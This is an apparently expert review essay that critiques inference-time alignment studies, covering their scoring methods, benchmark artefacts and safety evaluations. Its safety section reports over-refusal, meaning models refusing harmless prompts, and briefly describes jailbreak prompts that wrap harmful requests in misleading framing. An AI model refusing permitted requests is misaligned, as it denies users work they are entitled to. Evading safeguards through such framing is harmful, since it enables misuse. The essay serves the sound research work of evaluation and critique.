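Suppose two methods are equally good, and each would score 50% on all nine pairs in the long run. With 100 questions per pair, chance moves each score by about five points in either direction, so the old method's lowest score across the nine pairs will average about 43%. A researcher who picks that pair as the hard case and runs the new method on it should expect a score of 50%. That looks like a gain of 7 points, or 17% in relative terms, even though the new method is no better. The pair with the old method's highest score would show an equal loss on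 average, but a researcher looking for hard cases wouldn't pick it.

The effect in the BlendIn study is probably smaller than this. The two methods answered the same questions and usually chose the same tokens, so chance affected their scores in similar ways and largely cancels out when they are compared. Qwen→Llama still had by far the lowest GSM8K score of the three pairs on the full set, so its difficulty was not an accident of the sample. Regression to the mean is a reason to doubt the size of the improvement, but not to doubt that some pairs are harder than others.

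Selection would mainly affect the part of the score that differs between the methods. On some questions, changing a single token turns a wrong solution into a right one by chance. For the two Qwen-guided pairs, the average gain over the three benchmarks fell from 1.8 points in the small samples to 0.7 on the full sets. Quoting the largest of 18 differences adds a second kind of selection, and dividing that difference by a very low baseline magnifies any part of it that is due to chance.

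The loose definition of a hard pair makes this worse. The paper calls a pair hard when it has a high intervention rate and a poor score, but sets no fixed limit for either. Its advice on tuning applies when the rate exceeds 20% and performance is unsatisfactory. But rates vary with the task as much as with the pair. Gemma→Gemma, one of the good pairs, reached 28% on XSTest, while Qwen→Gemma had only 23% on GSM8K. Defining hard pairs by intervention rate alone, with a limit set in advance for each benchmark, would at least avoid choosing pairs by the score that the new method is supposed to improve. It would not remove the problem completely, because intervention rate and score are related.

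### BlendIn on specialist models

The same three researchers tested BlendIn again in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, as a baseline for a newer method that steers the target's internal activations. The targets were specialist models for code, maths and medicine, and both blending methods used guidance from the target's own model family.

| Test | Target alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
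| Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| XSTest, with the maths model | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Refusal of unsafe medical questions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

BlendIn matched the unguided target on all three tests to two decimal places, and Nudging was slightly ahead each time. The medical model had almost no room to improve, and the differences on the other two are small, but the order is the reverse of that in the first paper. A plausible reason is that blending lets a confident specialist keep more of its own choices, including the unsafe ones. BlendIn was faster, taking 2.8 times the target's normal time per coding question, compared with 7 times for Nudging in the same software.

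The follow-up also contains the clearest case of guidance lowering a model's score. On its own, Mathstral-7B, the maths specialist, scored 79.0% on GSM8K. Under BlendIn, it scored between 75.8% and 76.5% with guidance from Llama, Gemma or Ministral models, but only 27.7% with guidance from Qwen3-8B. Of the wrong answers, 84.8% contained the correct number somewhere in the text. In these cases, the combined models had solved the problem but kept writing, and the scoring program picked up a different number from the continuation. Qwen's models were also the worst guides for the Llama target in the first study.

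*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* attributes this to the guidance model overriding the target model when it would have stopped. This explanation is hard to reconcile with BlendIn's trigger, which intervenes only when the target's top token has a probability below 0.4, so a confident end-of-text marker should survive. The evidence for the claim is a count of outputs in which an end marker appears before generation stops. In those outputs, one of the models' end markers was emitted, but the program kept generating. A fault in how the program handles end markers from two different model families would produce the same result.

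Whichever explanation is right, writing past the end of the answer did not by itself ruin the score. It happened in 99.1% of outputs with Llama's guidance and 99.2% with Qwen's, but it hid the correct answer in only 16.5% of outputs with Llama's guidance, compared with 61.3% with Qwen's. The difference came from what the models wrote after they had finished. If Qwen3-1.7B had a similar effect in the original grid, some of the low GSM8K scores for its pairs would reflect how the program extracted the answers, and the arithmetic may have been better than the scores suggest.

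## How much of the gain comes from prompting, answer format and scoring

A pretrained model that scores 7% on school arithmetic may be unable to do the arithmetic, or it may be able to do it but fail to give an answer that the scoring program can find. Fixing either problem raises the score, so a gain over the unprompted model doesn't show which one was fixed. For the largest gains in the Nudging paper, the evidence points mostly to the second problem.

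### Scores below guessing

The prompt that Fei and colleagues used for the standard benchmarks ended with the question, and the pretrained models often continued the question instead of answering it. After a multiple-choice question with four people as options, Gemma-2-27b added Richard Branson as option E and Steve Jobs as option F, then kept listing business people until the text broke off. For a one-step subtraction problem about apples, it wrote only empty step labels, numbered 1 to 86.

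Six of the 11 tasks offer a fixed set of answers, so we know roughly what guessing would score.

| Task | Guessing | Gemma-2-27b alone | With a three-example prompt | With Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 17.7 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.2 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.0 | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| StrategyQA | 50 | 21.3 | 50.2 | 62.3 |
| Sports | 50 | 7.9 | 45.9 | 63.0 |
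| Coin flip | 50 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 42.7 |

Gemma-2-27b alone scored below chance on all six. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because a model that knew nothing but always picked an option would have scored higher. Presumably, many of the replies contained no usable answer.

The unprompted maths scores are similarly odd, as they evidently don't track how hard the problems are. Llama-2-70b scored 10.0 on GSM8K and only 4.4 on MultiArith, although MultiArith's problems are simpler and the model's aligned counterpart did better on them than on GSM8K's (63.9 against 48.5).

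### What a prompt can do by itself

In-context alignment is the natural control because it needs no second model. Lin and colleagues wrote the prompt, which first describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant that may refuse controversial requests. It then gives three worked examples, about renewable energy, questioning a suspect without violating their rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. In the last example, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and makes constructive suggestions. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

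Fei and colleagues used this prompt with the same three pretrained targets:

| Target | GSM8K: alone | Prompt | Nudging | 11 tasks: alone | Prompt | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 10.0 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 6.7 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 12.4 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-7b | 18.8 | 17.0 | 24.2 | 28.9 | 16.2 | 40.8 |

(Their summary gives the Llama-2 average with the prompt as 47.6, but the individual scores average 46.6.)

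With Gemma-2, the prompt alone produced 94% of Nudging's gain on GSM8K and 82% of its average gain. With Llama-2, the prompt produced a slightly larger gain than Nudging on GSM8K and about half of Nudging's average gain. None of the prompt's three examples involves arithmetic, so it can't have taught the models how to solve GSM8K problems, most of which Gemma-2-27b could already solve.

The usual few-shot baseline instead takes its worked examples from the task itself. Fei and colleagues did not test such a baseline, so the results above may understate what prompting can do. Lin and colleagues also have an eight-example version of their prompt, which includes one maths example and one coding example and would have matched these benchmarks more closely.

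Nudging's average lead over the prompt, 11.3 points for Llama-2 and 10.5 for Gemma-2, depends heavily on the three tasks with two possible answers (StrategyQA, sports and the coin flip). Without them, the leads fall to 5.1 and 6.6 points. The prompt did better than Nudging on MMLU and ARC-Challenge with both models. But on the coin flip, the prompt lowered Llama-2-70b's score from 47.7 to 9.2, possibly because the long, careful style of the examples encouraged the same 50% answer that the aligned models tend to give.

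In Nudging, the prompt had its clearest effect on OLMo-7b, which treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused to answer them. Its score fell from 71.0 to 3.1 on CommonsenseQA and from 22.4 to zero on the coin flip. The torture example and the sentence about refusing may well be the cause, but Fei and colleagues did not report a run without them. The failure is hard to predict from other models. When Lin and colleagues replaced all three examples for Mistral-7b, the average grade hardly changed (4.64 against 4.63).

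Nudging has the advantage of not needing a suitable prompt for each model family. But the comparison somewhat favors Nudging, because Fei and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each family while using one prompt for all families. A fair test would allow both methods the same amount of tuning.

On open-ended requests, with responses graded from 1 to 5, the prompt scored 0.15 higher than Nudging with Llama-2, 0.04 higher with Gemma-2 and 0.03 lower with OLMo. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, Llama-2-70b scored 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with the prompt, slightly above the chat version's 4.67.

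The style of the examples had a large effect on these grades. Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with the restyled ones and the description of the assistant. Some of that difference is almost automatic, since GPT-4 graded the replies for clarity and engagement. Its factuality grades also rose, from 3.56 to 4.16, but a judge may find a well-organised reply more believable.

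### Running past the answer

Fei and colleagues scored maths problems by taking the last number in a reply as the answer. This works well if the model stops when it has finished. But suppose a pretrained model correctly answers 6, then writes another problem about a car that travels 120 miles in 2 hours. The scoring program takes 2 as the answer and marks it wrong.

Many of the sample outputs continue past the answer. Asked how many sweets a boy had eaten, Llama-2-70b answered 17 and then wrote a series of problems about a car's speed, so the last number in the output was 15. This did not affect its score, because the correct answer was 9. None of the nine printed maths outputs from pretrained models shows a correct answer lost because of later text. Six gave a wrong answer first, two never attempted a calculation, and one broke off partway through a solution.

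The unfinished solution, by Gemma-2-27b, lost points in another way. The problem was to find how many more cherries Robert had than Jerry. The model spent much of its output listing and repeating eight steps, then found Richard's share correctly and set up the right equation for Jerry's. The text ended there, presumably at the length limit, so its last number was 60 instead of the correct answer, 20.

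Nine selected outputs are too few to estimate how many points pretrained models lose by generating text after they should have stopped. The loss can be very large in other settings, such as when Qwen3-8B guided Mathstral-7B with BlendIn.

Nudging has two safeguards that the target model lacks when it runs alone. First, the guidance model can end the reply. Second, the software limits repetition by discarding long passages from the target that already appear in the answer, and by stopping if the guidance model supplies the same word three times in a row. Either safeguard could raise the score without making any calculation more accurate.

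One control would be to cut the target's saved outputs at the first new "Question:" or "Instruction:" and score them again, without generating new ones. This would show how much of Nudging's gain comes from stopping at the right time, though it wouldn't help a model that writes only empty steps. Running the target with the same repetition control as Nudging would show how much that other safeguard contributes.

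### When the format decides the score

Scoring can also hide an aligned model's ability. Llama-3-70b-instruct scored 2.7% for joining last letters, but 94% if capitals counted as correct. Nudging's score of 42.0% is 39 points above the aligned model's under the strict rule and 52 points below it under the looser one. The share of the gap recovered changes from about -26% to 13%, assuming the scores for Nudging and the target model stay the same. They might not, since the guidance model could have introduced capitals into Nudging's replies too.

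It's also unclear which scoring rule produced the 2.7%. Fei and colleagues say that GPT-4o judged every task except maths by checking whether answers were equivalent to the reference, but they explain this result in terms of exact-match accuracy. Either this task was scored differently, or GPT-4o marked capital letters as wrong. The same check would be useful for Gemma-2-2b-it, which scored only 4.7 on the task, because Nudging's average gain over that model depends heavily on this task.

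Scoring only the final answer has the opposite problem, since it gives credit to replies with faulty reasoning. In one MultiArith problem, Emily plants 29 of her 41 seeds in a big garden and puts four in each small one. OLMo's reply with Nudging invented several fractions, divided 24 seeds by 7 per garden and still arrived at the correct answer of 3 small gardens. OLMo's printed GSM8K reply also reached the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. With Gemma-2, a reply to a coin-flip problem stated that a flipped coin could land either way, then concluded that the coin was no longer heads up, which matched the reference answer.

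These examples don't show how often this happens, and the aligned models may do it too. But Nudging's lead over the aligned OLMo model depends on MultiArith, so it would be worth checking the working there before concluding that the combination is better at arithmetic.

### Is alignment superficial?

The large effect of a short prompt fits the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which kinds of format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment training, and *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts and replies with a consistent style.

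The token comparison by Lin and colleagues is more direct evidence. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens ranked below third in the pretrained model's distribution. The differences shrank as a reply went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a pretrained model could continue fluently to the answer. This supports the hypothesis for everyday questions, but counting tokens gives a greeting the same weight as a decisive step in a proof. Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need training.

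*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) presents evidence against the stronger versions of the idea that a little training on format is enough. When the researchers fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples, style and formatting improved quickly and levelled off at about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. At 100 examples, replies could look right while being wrong.

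The same paper reports that total mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. For Llama-3-8B, r² (the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for) was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors on maths, and 0.99 and 0.83 on multi-step questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than the continued improvement, because reasoning errors are part of the total. The paper also acknowledges that models may have learned to apply their reasoning better instead of acquiring more of it, which a defender of the hypothesis could accept.

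Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original statement of the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Supporters rely on different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, or how much is possible at inference time alone. Critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off very quickly.

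Style and ability are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) added only what it classed as superficial knowledge to a pretrained model. In its example, an opening such as "To find" changed a direct and inaccurate answer into an orderly solution. The paper describes this as restyling, but it affects whether the answer is correct, because each step the model writes becomes input for the next. A change that is superficial in form can therefore still count as a real improvement.

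### Steering pretrained models to reason

A harder test is whether long reasoning is already present in a pretrained model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs, each with a pretrained model and a version trained to reason. Four of the trained versions learned by reinforcement learning, four by imitating solutions from DeepSeek's R1, and one by both.

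The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, based on the activations each sentence produced. They then trained a steering vector for each category, a set of numbers that induces that category's behaviour when added to the pretrained model's activations. During generation, the software compares the two models' next tokens and keeps the token if they match. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the pretrained model continues with that category's vector added.

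Two of the reasoning models started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training method | Test | Pretrained | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Imitation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Imitation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

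Across three maths tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The abstract gives 11% for models trained by imitation, but the four pairs trained only by imitation average about 8%. Including the model trained by both methods raises the average to 11%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that limits in how they trained their vectors could also explain the low recovery for imitation. The vectors recovered about 20% of the gap between a pretrained model and its imitation-trained version, while Zhang and colleagues' ThinkLogit recovered 30% for the same pair. The benchmarks differed, though, and ThinkLogit's small reasoning model may have contributed abilities of its own.

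The steered model needs the finished reasoning model to run alongside it, so the 76% doesn't mean that a user could get most of the benefit without training. The reasoning model almost always scored higher alone than the steered model did. Running it also provides valuable information about where the pretrained model is about to depart from a better solution.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering can't simply pass on the answers, because for these models it affects only about 5% to 12% of tokens and uses a handful of vectors. But steering this sparse could still pass on some information about the answers. Fifty choices among 15 vectors could in principle carry almost 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. Still, it seems unlikely that the vectors encode full answers.

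The control experiments are more convincing. On two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions lowered scores below those without steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% with the larger model and −8% with the smaller one. The pretrained models evidently had useful reasoning behaviours, but a trained model determined which to use and where. Nudging uses only the target's uncertainty to choose where to intervene.

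### Why elicitation still counts

A defender of inference-time alignment can reply that its whole purpose is to bring out existing ability. Fei and colleagues argue that core abilities come from pretraining, so the fact that Gemma-2-27b could already do arithmetic is consistent with their view. For someone who needs answers, a system that scores 74.6 is far more useful than one that scores 6.7, whatever the reason for the difference.

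This reply is right, but it means that Nudging should be compared with other ways of eliciting the same ability. Someone with both models could run the target alone, give it the three-example prompt, or run the guidance model alone. Nudging's average gain over the best of these three on each task is 4.5 points with Llama-2, 5.6 with Gemma-2 and 3.4 with OLMo. It scores higher than the best alternative on six, six and five of the 11 tasks respectively. The task of joining last letters again accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the average gain falls to 2.0 points with Llama-2 and 3.7 with Gemma-2.

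This comparison is slightly unfair to Nudging because the best alternative was chosen after the scores were known. A user would have to choose using a small sample of questions and would sometimes choose wrongly. But the alternatives don't include a few-shot prompt written for each task, which might well do better than the general one.

Fei and colleagues note that examples in a prompt take up space in the model's context window. But Lin and colleagues point out that software can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result, whereas Nudging has to run a second model for every reply.

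## Tests on safety tasks

A program scoring a safety benchmark has to decide whether each reply counts as a refusal, rather than find an answer as it would on a maths benchmark. Two reasonable ways of deciding can give very different results. For AlignBeam on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average gain is 53 points by one scoring method and 31 by the other. Chawla and colleagues report both figures, and their control experiments suggest which parts of AlignBeam matter.

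### The AlignBeam experiments

The five targets have 7 or 8 billion parameters. MedLlama-3-8B, Finance-Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct are specialists in medicine, finance and maths, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base are general pretrained models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct guides all five and shares a tokeniser only with Qwen3-8B-Base. (In their abstract for the ICML conference, Chawla and colleagues count seven pairs, but the full paper has these five and several side experiments.)

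The tests fall into three groups:

- Harmful requests come from AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench-Standard (167), HarmBench-Contextual (62), Sorry-Bench (440) and WildJailbreak (up to 1,315). WildJailbreak wraps each request in several sentences of misleading framing.
- Over-refusal tests use OR-Bench-Hard (855 harmless prompts), JBB-Benign (100 harmless prompts) and XSTest (450 prompts, some of them harmful).
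- Utility tests use GSM8K for the maths model and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for the medical one.

The main measure is string-match refusal, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, including "sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "harmful". The secondary measure is a judge score, the share of replies that a separate classifier labels harmless. Replies are limited to 150 tokens.

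Chawla and colleagues say that fine-tuning eroded the specialist models' safety, but they did not test these models before fine-tuning. On AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined, the medical and finance models refused 34.5% and 28.1% of requests, while Llama-3.1-8B, which never had alignment training, refused 16.9%. The specialist models may have had little safety training to lose.

A side experiment tests erosion more directly by fine-tuning the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wealth-management conversations. The model's judge score on Sorry-Bench fell from 83.6 to 75.7. On HarmBench-Standard, the printed scores are 95.2 both before and after fine-tuning, although the paper's text reports a fall of 3.6 points.

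### Large gains on AdvBench, small ones on WildJailbreak

The table gives string-match refusal rates without and with AlignBeam, in percent.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | HarmBench-Contextual | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 9.7 → 69.4 | 18.0 → 63.2 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 30.6 → 80.6 | 55.2 → 65.7 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
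| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 9.7 → 61.3 | 13.2 → 45.0 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 8.1 → 79.0 | 10.9 → 61.4 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 37.1 → 71.0 | 39.5 → 63.4 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
| Average gain | +53.4 | +50.5 | +53.2 | +32.4 | +1.5 |

The average gain is over 50 points on three of the tests but only 1.5 on WildJailbreak, where every target refused at most a third of the requests with AlignBeam. The finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points.

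Chawla and colleagues attribute that fall to wording. They say the finance model often added cautionary phrases that matched the list, and AlignBeam replaced them with polite refusals that did not. They add that the judge score rose to 41.4, which would confirm that the model had become safer. But in their full results, the unguided finance model has a judge score of 43.2, so the model became slightly less safe by that measure too.

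They explain the weak results on WildJailbreak by noting that AlignBeam normally mixes only the first six tokens, while harmful content can appear later. If this were the whole explanation, mixing more tokens should help. The maths model had 20 mixed tokens, yet its judge score on WildJailbreak rose by only 6.4 points, compared with 8.6 for Llama-3.1-8B with six. The target models differ, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it doesn't suggest that a longer mixed opening solves the problem.

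Another possibility is that the guidance model also complies with these prompts. Chawla and colleagues don't report how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refuses when it runs alone, on this or any other set of harmful prompts. That refusal rate would help show whether the target model fails to follow good guidance or receives bad guidance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper also gives judge scores for the aligned counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

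| Test | Target | With AlignBeam | Aligned counterpart | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97% |
| HarmBench-Standard | 49.1 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 92% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 81% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 53.2 | 80.7 | 98.4 | 61% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 | 21% |

AlignBeam nearly matches ordinary alignment training on direct requests but falls far short of it on disguised ones. It can also undo some of the effect of that training. When Chawla and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge score on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2 to 52.0, and with the wealth-management version of that model, it fell from 81.4 to 62.9. These drops are much too large to be chance on 1,315 prompts. As with Nudging on Llama-3, guidance from a weaker model can replace better behaviour that the target model already had.

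### How the scoring changes the result

Chawla and colleagues prefer string matching because pretrained models often respond to harmful prompts with incoherent or repetitive text. The judge correctly classifies this text as harmless, which makes the unguided model look safer than it is. String matching misses refusals in unusual wording, so the paper describes the gain it measures as a lower bound on the true gain.

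The paper's example compares two scores for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, 16.9% by string match and 49.1% by judge, but they come from different test sets. The 16.9% covers AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard together, while the 49.1% covers only HarmBench-Standard. On both sets together, the model scores 16.9% by string match and 51.7% by judge, a gap of 34.8 points. On HarmBench-Standard alone, it scores 15.0% and 49.1%, a gap of 34.1 points.

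The claim about a lower bound can be checked by comparing the average gains under each measure:

| Test | Gain by string match | Gain by judge |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 53.4 | 30.7 |
| HarmBench-Standard | 50.5 | 35.0 |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 53.2 | 30.3 |
| Sorry-Bench | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 1.5 | 4.6 |

AlignBeam's gain is larger under string matching than under the judge on four of the five tests. String matching undercounts safe replies, but its measured gain is a lower bound only if it misses at least as many safe replies with AlignBeam as without it. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the string-matching score is 35 points below the judge's without AlignBeam and only 4 points below with it, so string matching inflates the gain.

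The judge's smaller gain is more relevant to whether a user can obtain harmful instructions, because incoherent text is harmless. String matching is more useful to someone who wants the model to decline clearly, although it can't tell a clear refusal from a passing "sorry". Chawla and colleagues say AlignBeam's own replies are never incoherent because the judge inside the method filters such text out. But that judge rates only harm, and nonsense would presumably get a low rating. They also don't report how many of the baseline replies were incoherent. Reading a few hundred of the baseline replies and sorting them into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense would resolve most of this uncertainty.

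String matching can also overcount refusals. On the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, it counted 30 refusals by the unguided Llama-3.1-8B, but the judge, Llama Guard, labelled only 11 replies harmless. So at least 19 replies contained a listed phrase but were still labelled harmful. This can happen when a model apologises and then complies, or mentions that something is illegal while explaining how to do it. The AdvBench and HarmBench tests did not use Llama Guard, so their high baseline scores may also depend on the choice of judge.

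The two measures differ most when the guidance model is changed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guiding Llama-3.1-8B, string-match refusal on AdvBench fell from 17.5% to 7.1%, while the judge score rose from 52.5 to 99.6. Chawla and colleagues explain that this model's polite refusals don't match the list of refusal phrases, likely in part because the list contains "I cannot" but not "I can't". By judge score, this guidance model did better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all four harmful sets where both ran, including HarmBench-Contextual (98.4 against 80.7). String-match refusal, the paper's main measure, favors Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct instead.

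The string-match results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. For AlignBeam applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one appendix lists a refusal rate of 35.6% on AdvBench and another lists 99.0%, with apparently identical settings.

### Over-refusal

For Llama-3.1-8B, AlignBeam raised the refusal rate from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10.0% to 26.0% on JBB-Benign. All of these prompts are harmless, so the model refused more prompts it should have answered, provided the phrase list detects refusals reliably here. It may not, since a helpful answer can easily contain "harmful" or "I do not".

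The increase on XSTest is larger, from 5.6% to 40.0%, and Chawla and colleagues describe all of it as over-refusal. But they ran all 450 prompts, 200 of which are unsafe, so a perfect model would refuse 44.4%. AlignBeam's 180 refusals could all be of unsafe prompts or all be of safe ones, which puts its over-refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts anywhere from 0% to 72%. Reporting separate rates for the safe and unsafe prompts would show the actual over-refusal rate without any new runs.

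The 40.0% also conflicts with another experiment, in which Chawla and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B at several guidance weights. At the default weight of 0.5, the refusal rate on XSTest was 24.4%. Randomness in generation is unlikely to explain the difference, because three runs with different random seeds gave 40.0%, 40.0% and 45.6%.

The same experiment undercuts the paper's claim that over-refusal hardly depends on the weight. The claim holds for OR-Bench-Hard, where the rate stayed between 17.8% and 20.2%. But on XSTest, refusals rose from 5.6% at a weight of 0.1 to 16.4% at 0.25 and 24.4% at 0.5. At the same weights, refusals on AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined rose from 38.0% to 75.8% and then 91.0%. Users who raise the weight to refuse more harmful prompts may therefore also get more over-refusal.

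The judge scores don't measure over-refusal. Llama Guard, the judge for these sets, only labels replies safe or unsafe, so it can't distinguish a helpful answer from a refusal. By the paper's definition, a high score on a harmless set is good, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 3.0 on JBB-Benign and 1.5 on OR-Bench-Hard. These two scores appear to be the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. On XSTest, the same model scores 44.4. A scoring program would report that number if Llama Guard labeled every reply safe and the program counted that label as correct only for the 200 unsafe prompts. If so, the paper's conclusion that several blending methods share an over-refusal "floor" of about 40% on XSTest is a result of the scoring program.

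### Which parts of AlignBeam do the work

Most of the controls use Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The table gives string-match refusal rates, which should be high on the first three tests and low on the last two.

| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Target with a safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
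| AlignBeam, unaligned guidance model | 69.4 | 52.1 | 35.2 | 25.4 | not given |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 61.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Fixed refusal prefix | 97.7 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard as a prompt filter | 99.4 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |

With the unaligned, pretrained version of Qwen2.5-3B as the guidance model, AlignBeam still produced between half and two-thirds of its gain on the three harmful sets in the table. Across these sets and HarmBench-Contextual, it raised refusals by about 24 to 52 points, to between 35% and 69%. The aligned version added another 25 to 28 points on the three sets and 40 on HarmBench-Contextual.

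Beam search, the step that generates three candidates and picks the safest, seems to contribute little, although Chawla and colleagues credit it with the first part of the gain. In another experiment, they mixed only the first token of each candidate, and refusals rose to just 30.4% on AdvBench and 17.4% on HarmBench-Standard, even though the search and the judge were both active. When they instead removed the judge and returned the top-ranked candidate, refusals on AdvBench rose to 97.9%.

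A better explanation is that pretrained Qwen models already tend to refuse. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests without any guidance. If pretrained Qwen2.5-3B behaves similarly, it is a poor stand-in for a model with no safety behaviour, and the control understates how much a guidance model contributes. A pretrained model from a family that rarely refuses would be a better control.

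Mixing the next few tokens made the largest difference. With the guidance weight at 0.85, three mixed steps raised AdvBench refusals to 92.7%, and twenty raised them only to 97.3%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 22.7% with three steps to 32.4% with twenty. The AdvBench results fit the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects a reply's first tokens, at least for direct requests.

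If the mixed opening begins with a standard refusal, the software also limits the continuation to about 26 tokens at the default setting, so the target has little room to switch to complying. This rule helps without relying on the guidance model, and any of the baselines could use it.

### The fixed-prefix baseline

The fixed-prefix baseline starts the reply with "I cannot comply with that request because..." and lets the target model continue. It beats AlignBeam on every harmful set in the table, including HarmBench-Contextual (85.5% to 79.0%). It also over-refuses slightly more, by 1.4 points (about 12 prompts) on OR-Bench-Hard and 3 points (3 prompts) on JBB-Benign. By judge score, the two methods tie at 91.6 on HarmBench-Standard, and the baseline leads on the other three sets.

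The results don't fit that description of the baseline, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that a single fixed sentence does nearly everything the second model does. The prefix contains "I cannot", so if every reply began with it, string matching would count 100% refusals on every set, including the harmless ones. Either the scoring ignored the prefix or some replies didn't include it. If the scoring ignored it, users with harmless questions would have received a refusal far more often than 23.7% of the time.

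The fixed-prefix baseline's running time is also suspicious. A fixed prefix needs no second model and should add almost no time, but Chawla and colleagues report that the baseline took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the target alone. They also list one of AlignBeam's mixing variants among the baseline's settings. Perhaps the guidance model was running too, with the prefix added to its input. In that case the baseline is another version of AlignBeam, and its success is weak evidence that the second model is unnecessary.

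The safety prompt is a weak control because it gave a pretrained model instructions without examples, and pretrained models often don't follow instructions. The three-example prompt by Lin and colleagues, which includes a refusal, would be a much stronger control.

Llama Guard blocks more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also more harmless ones, so which is better depends on how common each kind of request is. If a deployment received 10 requests like those in AdvBench and 990 like those in OR-Bench-Hard, Llama Guard would block about 0.5 more harmful requests than AlignBeam and about 121 more harmless ones. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, it would block 25 more harmful requests and 61 more harmless ones. The comparison also depends on the kind of harmful request, since Llama Guard's lead in blocking them is 24 points on Sorry-Bench.

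### Does AlignBeam preserve the specialists' skills?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that AlignBeam preserves task utility, because accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on each of the two utility tests. On GSM8K, the maths model fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, a difference of about five questions out of 1,319. On MedQA, the medical model fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, or about nine questions out of 2,243.

The MedQA score is too low to support the conclusion. MedQA's questions have four or five options, depending on the version, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. The medical specialist model scored 13.1%, so it was evidently failing to give answers that the program could recognise. Most of its medical knowledge would then not show in the score, and AlignBeam could destroy much of that knowledge without changing the result, which could fall by only 13 points at most.

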